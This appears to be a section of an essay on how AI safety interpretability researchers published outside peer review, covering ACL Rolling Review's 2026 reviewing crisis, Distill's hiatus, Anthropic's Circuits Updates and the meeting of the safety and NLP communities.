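The system is under much more strain than when safety researchers first complained about it. The editors of ACL Rolling Review (ARR) published these figures in June 2026 in a letter explaining why they had given authors extra reviewing work. The last row assumes three reviews per paper, as the *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* require.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
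|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Reviews needed per reviewer | 3.7 | 4.8 | +32% |

In May 2025, ARR began assigning reviews to any qualified author and expected an average of about four per person (*Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*, 2025). In May 2026, it lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave more work to authors with several submissions. The editors admitted that this might make the reviews worse.

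In the June letter, the editors called the surplus of good-faith submissions a "luxury problem". In September, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) called the situation a reviewing crisis. It states that 38% of the May submissions, or about 6,500 papers, came from authors with no available publication record, and that some were spam. Most of these authors had submitted only one paper, so a limit on prolific authors would not have solved the problem.

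Since October 2026, ARR has reviewed only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. To be guaranteed a review, a submission must name a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair in that cycle and who vouches that the paper is ready for a top conference. Each person can support at most two submissions. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and ARR rejects without review any that are not drawn. No author may submit more than 20 papers in a cycle, or more than five as first author.

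The new policy makes NLP conferences harder to enter for a safety researcher who has published only on forums. That person now needs a qualified colleague willing to take on up to five reviews for the paper, or has to rely on the lottery. An author who lost the October lottery would have to wait twelve weeks for the next deadline, on 4 January. Under the 2025 rules, a reviewer needed at least two papers from the main ACL venues, so someone with several papers at ICLR and none in NLP did not qualify. ARR relaxed the criteria in August 2026 and plans to match newcomers with mentors, but it refused to give them one free submission.

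The policy strengthens the current complaint about access and delay. It is not evidence that ARR treats exploratory work worse than other work, because the cap applies to every topic and the lottery ignores content. If the cap works, each reviewer will have fewer papers and more time for unfamiliar ones. The policy came too late to explain why safety researchers chose forums between 2021 and 2023. Researchers who chose forums then are more likely to be affected by the policy now, because they have fewer of the publications and contacts that a guaranteed review requires.

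## What publishing without review gained and lost

Until mid-2023, most safety researchers who studied model internals published without peer review. They avoided its delays and page limits but lost whatever benefits it provides.

### Why Distill stopped

The Circuits thread appeared in Distill, a reviewed web journal for interactive articles about machine learning. Distill's founders hoped that universities would treat explanations and visualisations as real publications if a journal published them. On 2 July 2021, after five years, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that might become permanent. Chris Olah was one of four people who drafted the announcement.

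Distill's editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. They had spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams and writing in some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. The same editor might coach an author and then have to reject the article. Critics saw favouritism when editors published in their own journal, so Distill held back several editors' articles that it thought readers would value. The founders' plan to make unusual formats respectable by publishing them in a journal had also failed. Institutions that were open to such formats took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and the rest did not change their minds because a journal had published them.

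The editors now expected most papers to do better without a journal, largely because of incentives. In ordinary review, authors have the most at stake but little control, while reviewers have too much to read and no reason to hurry. Authors who ask colleagues for comments run the process themselves, and get help from people who don't also have to decide whether to accept the paper.

The announcement also lists benefits of journal review, which can catch errors and results that nobody can reproduce, spare readers weak papers, and give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere. Hiding authors' names may make decisions fairer. Review can also push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. The editors doubted that journals were the best way to get these benefits, but their evidence was mostly their own experience. For example, they had seen reviewers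 work far harder on published discussions of a paper than on routine reviews.

By 2021 Distill's reviews had become much slower, and the editors were unsure whether they were worth the wait. Distill handled relatively few articles and had enthusiastic editors, so the number of submissions doesn't explain the slowdown. Careful reading takes time no matter who organises it, and authors who publish their own work still need someone to read it carefully.

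The Circuits thread had already partly departed from ordinary review. Distill presented its articles as early, exploratory research and invited experts in neighbouring fields to add critical comments. Anyone could suggest an article in an open Slack channel. The thread's earlier authors decided whether to include it, and if they disagreed, an uninvolved editor decided. According to the thread's introduction, the natural unit of publication seemed to be a short paper on one circuit or a small family of features. An eight-page limit would have been a minor obstacle to such papers, but the ban on interactive figures would still have applied.

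### Results for a lab meeting

Five months after Distill's announcement, Olah's group at Anthropic began the Transformer Circuits thread on its own website, where it publishes long reports and short notes called Circuits Updates. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023) already mixed ideas that the team expected to develop with minor points that it was unlikely ever to turn into a paper. In later editions, the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper", as Anthropic put it in April 2024.

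The June 2026 edition includes work that suits this format. A sparse autoencoder normally lists active features for every token, which can mean millions of them for one transcript. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson instead averaged a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the ordinary ones. Anthropic reported both results and linked to a full paper. A conference reviewer might reasonably have asked for a human judge or a second model before publication.

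The updates do get some checking. The June 2026 note lists Nick Turner as its editor, and Anthropic named Joshua Batson as the editor of an update in September 2025. Both are researchers who have worked on the team's papers. There are also informal checks. Emmanuel Ameisen, who led one of the team's large 2025 papers, said in the Latent Space podcast episode *The Utility of Interpretability* that before anyone polished the diagrams, colleagues tested the experimental results and ran interventions to see whether they believed them.

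Ameisen thought that one update, which revisited a jailbreak from the 2025 papers, had taken a few days. The papers took far longer, partly because the researchers laid out each main diagram by hand. Distill's editors had named this kind of effort as the main reason so few people wrote such articles, and it was still necessary outside the journal. Ameisen considered it worthwhile because clear articles attract people to the field. When someone at a team meeting asked who had joined at least partly because of one of these articles, everyone raised a hand. Everyone there had already joined, so their answers can't show how other readers reacted, but the articles clearly helped with recruitment.

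Unreviewed work also produced tools that academics took up. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the logit lens on LessWrong. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it widely used and cite later academic papers on similar methods. They also note the main criticism, that it gives a largely incomplete causal explanation, and say critics had made the same objection to older probing methods.

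### The charge of reinvention

A colleague can catch a faulty experiment but is less likely to notice a missing citation to work that neither they nor the author has read. NLP researchers complained about such omissions, mostly on social media, and Saphra and Wiegreffe collected their posts. In 2023, Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on representation engineering, a way of interpreting and controlling language models through their internal representations. He called the paper important but wrote that it failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines.

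Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Some of the other posts were milder than the phrases Saphra and Wiegreffe quote from them. Yoav Artzi, for example, wrote that an ability of language models was probably "not new", and that current models were probably much better at it than older ones.

Belinkov was right about the basic idea. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues had already steered a language model by changing its activations, and Bau and colleagues had done the same with translation systems. Belinkov co-wrote the translation study, so he had a stake in the matter.

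A better-known case allows a closer comparison. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Ameisen's explanation to Latent Space can be set beside the translation study step by step:

| Step | Translation system, 2018 | Claude, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the concept | Pick the neuron that best predicts verb tense | Train a sparse autoencoder, then pick its feature for the bridge |
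| Change it | Overwrite the neuron with a value based on its average for the other tense | Hold the feature at a high value |
| Check the output | See whether the translated verb changes tense | See whether Claude talks about the bridge |

The second and third steps are nearly the same experiment on a different model. The first step differs because an autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. Sparse coding wasn't new to NLP either. Saphra and Wiegreffe list papers on it going back to 2018. Anthropic's advance was to combine the two ideas and make them work on a commercial language model. The project was not entirely a reinvention, but the idea of controlling a model through its internal representations predates 2023.

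Induction heads are a clearer counterexample. In 2019, Olga Kovaleva and colleagues described predictable behaviour in individual attention heads. Anthropic's self-published 2022 report explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the report went beyond the earlier work and excited NLP researchers.

Nobody has counted how often safety researchers overlooked relevant papers, and complaints on social media are a poor sample. A reviewer who knew the NLP literature could have named missing papers before publication, but reviewers at general machine-learning conferences may not know it well, so peer review would not have caught every omission. Distill's argument for informal review depended on authors knowing whom to ask, and researchers who came from outside NLP often didn't know.

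Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many NLP researchers did not know the safety community existed, in reply to the objection safety researchers could make that NLP researchers never came to the forums. ACL papers are free online and appear in ordinary literature searches, but outsiders could not search the safety community's private channels and workshops.

### Safety researchers who wanted more academic papers

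Some safety researchers thought their own community published too little. In *Publish or perish*, David Krueger (2023) urged forum authors to write for academics. He added the cynical thought that not publishing protects a researcher's position, because anyone interested in the topic has to ask that researcher about it, and no stronger researcher comes along to make the work obsolete. He said he was describing an incentive, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

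Commenters found that explanation unconvincing, since anyone can read a forum post for free. They thought it more likely that authors had decided writing and submitting a paper wasn't worth the time. One estimated that getting results into a machine-learning conference would at least halve the amount of research some people did and shared with others in the field. Another, who had just moved from neuroscience, wanted other sciences to copy the forums, because experts there discuss work in public comments and readers don't have to wait months for reviews.

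The best reply came from a commenter who wrote for both forums and reviewed outlets. They warned that it is easy to think you are making progress on work that reviewers would have "quickly demolished as duplicative of work you're unaware of". This is close to Belinkov's complaint. The commenter recommended preprints as an easier first step, while admitting that they bring less feedback than review does. Even posting a preprint could take work, since moderators of arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, had rejected some forum posts hastily converted into papers.

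A later comment on *Publish or perish* reports a significant move towards academic publishing over the previous two years, which is consistent with the community's first ICLR papers appearing in 2023.

### Fear of speeding up AI

Other safety researchers held work back because they feared it would help companies build more capable AI. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways this could happen. A finding might directly suggest a better design, it might inspire someone else's capabilities research, or interpretability tools might let developers test ideas faster. They knew of two capabilities papers that gave Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, but of no case in which an attempt to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable.

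A paper on H3, a language-model design, had set off the discussion. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one participant recalled that people in AI safety saw H3 as a capabilities advance that came out of interpretability. The commenter did not think the paper should change anyone's mind much in either direction.

Hobbhahn and Chan suggested showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely, including probing and papers that merely find another circuit. They wrote that mechanistic interpretability seemed especially well suited to academic venues because it was less speculative than other safety work and overlapped with established fields. They also expected researchers to check their findings more carefully if they planned to publish them.

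Opinions in the community varied widely. One commenter argued that publishing was clearly good, because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities that safety would gain more from each paper. Another replied that the risk grows with success, because anyone who understood a network well enough to align it would also know how to build a stronger one. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* similarly says there are reasons to keep even interpretability research private, but that other reasons might outweigh them. Nanda, whose view Hobbhahn and Chan included in their post, opposed secrecy and told newcomers to worry less. He cared more about the field's taste and did not want its goal to become making a number go up.

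A researcher who didn't publish at a conference might have found reviewers too slow or too fond of novelty, but might equally have wanted fewer people to read the work. The lack of a conference paper is therefore weak evidence of discontent with review.

### The communities meet

In 2023 Belinkov also used social media to invite the safety community to submit to NLP venues, even if they disagreed with other approaches to interpretability. That year's BlackboxNLP workshop, held in Singapore on 7 December, received 66 submissions and accepted 29 full papers and 17 shorter abstracts, according to its proceedings, ACL's *BlackboxNLP* (2023). Its listed topics included mechanistic interpretability, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's paper on the Othello network had one of the eight slots for contributed talks.

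The day ended with an hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability, to which the organisers had invited researchers from the safety community. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the panel discussed the divide between the groups. Nanda conceded there that his community's new effort to publish at academic conferences had not extended to specialised NLP venues.

The next large meeting, ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* in July 2024, came from the safety community. Its six organisers included Nanda and Lawrence Chan, who 15 months earlier had asked whether such research should be public at all. They also included Mor Geva, who had published on language models' internals at EMNLP. David Bau gave the opening talk. According to the organisers of a later Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, the 2024 workshop received more than 140 submissions. That was over twice as many as BlackboxNLP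 had received seven months before. The call for papers welcomed negative results but set the same page limits as NLP conferences.

So far, academics have moved toward the safety community more than safety researchers have moved toward academia. Safety researchers were still rare at NLP venues in late 2024, while academics were speaking at the new workshops and increasingly calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe openly acknowledge some of the attractions. Students want to work on the subject, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, have given millions in grants. An NLP researcher may therefore adopt the label because of funding and student demand, without accepting the safety community's criticisms.

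Joint papers are better evidence of agreement, because co-authors have to settle on what their results mean. In 2024 Samuel Marks wrote a paper on circuits made of autoencoder features with Belinkov, Bau, Mueller and others. Atticus Geiger, who had developed interchange interventions in NLP, co-wrote the open-problems paper with Sharkey and colleagues. He also co-wrote the reply that rejected Makelov, Lange and Nanda's talk of an "interpretability illusion". When ICLR published the three researchers' paper in 2024, Geiger was its fourth author and the title still included the word "illusion".
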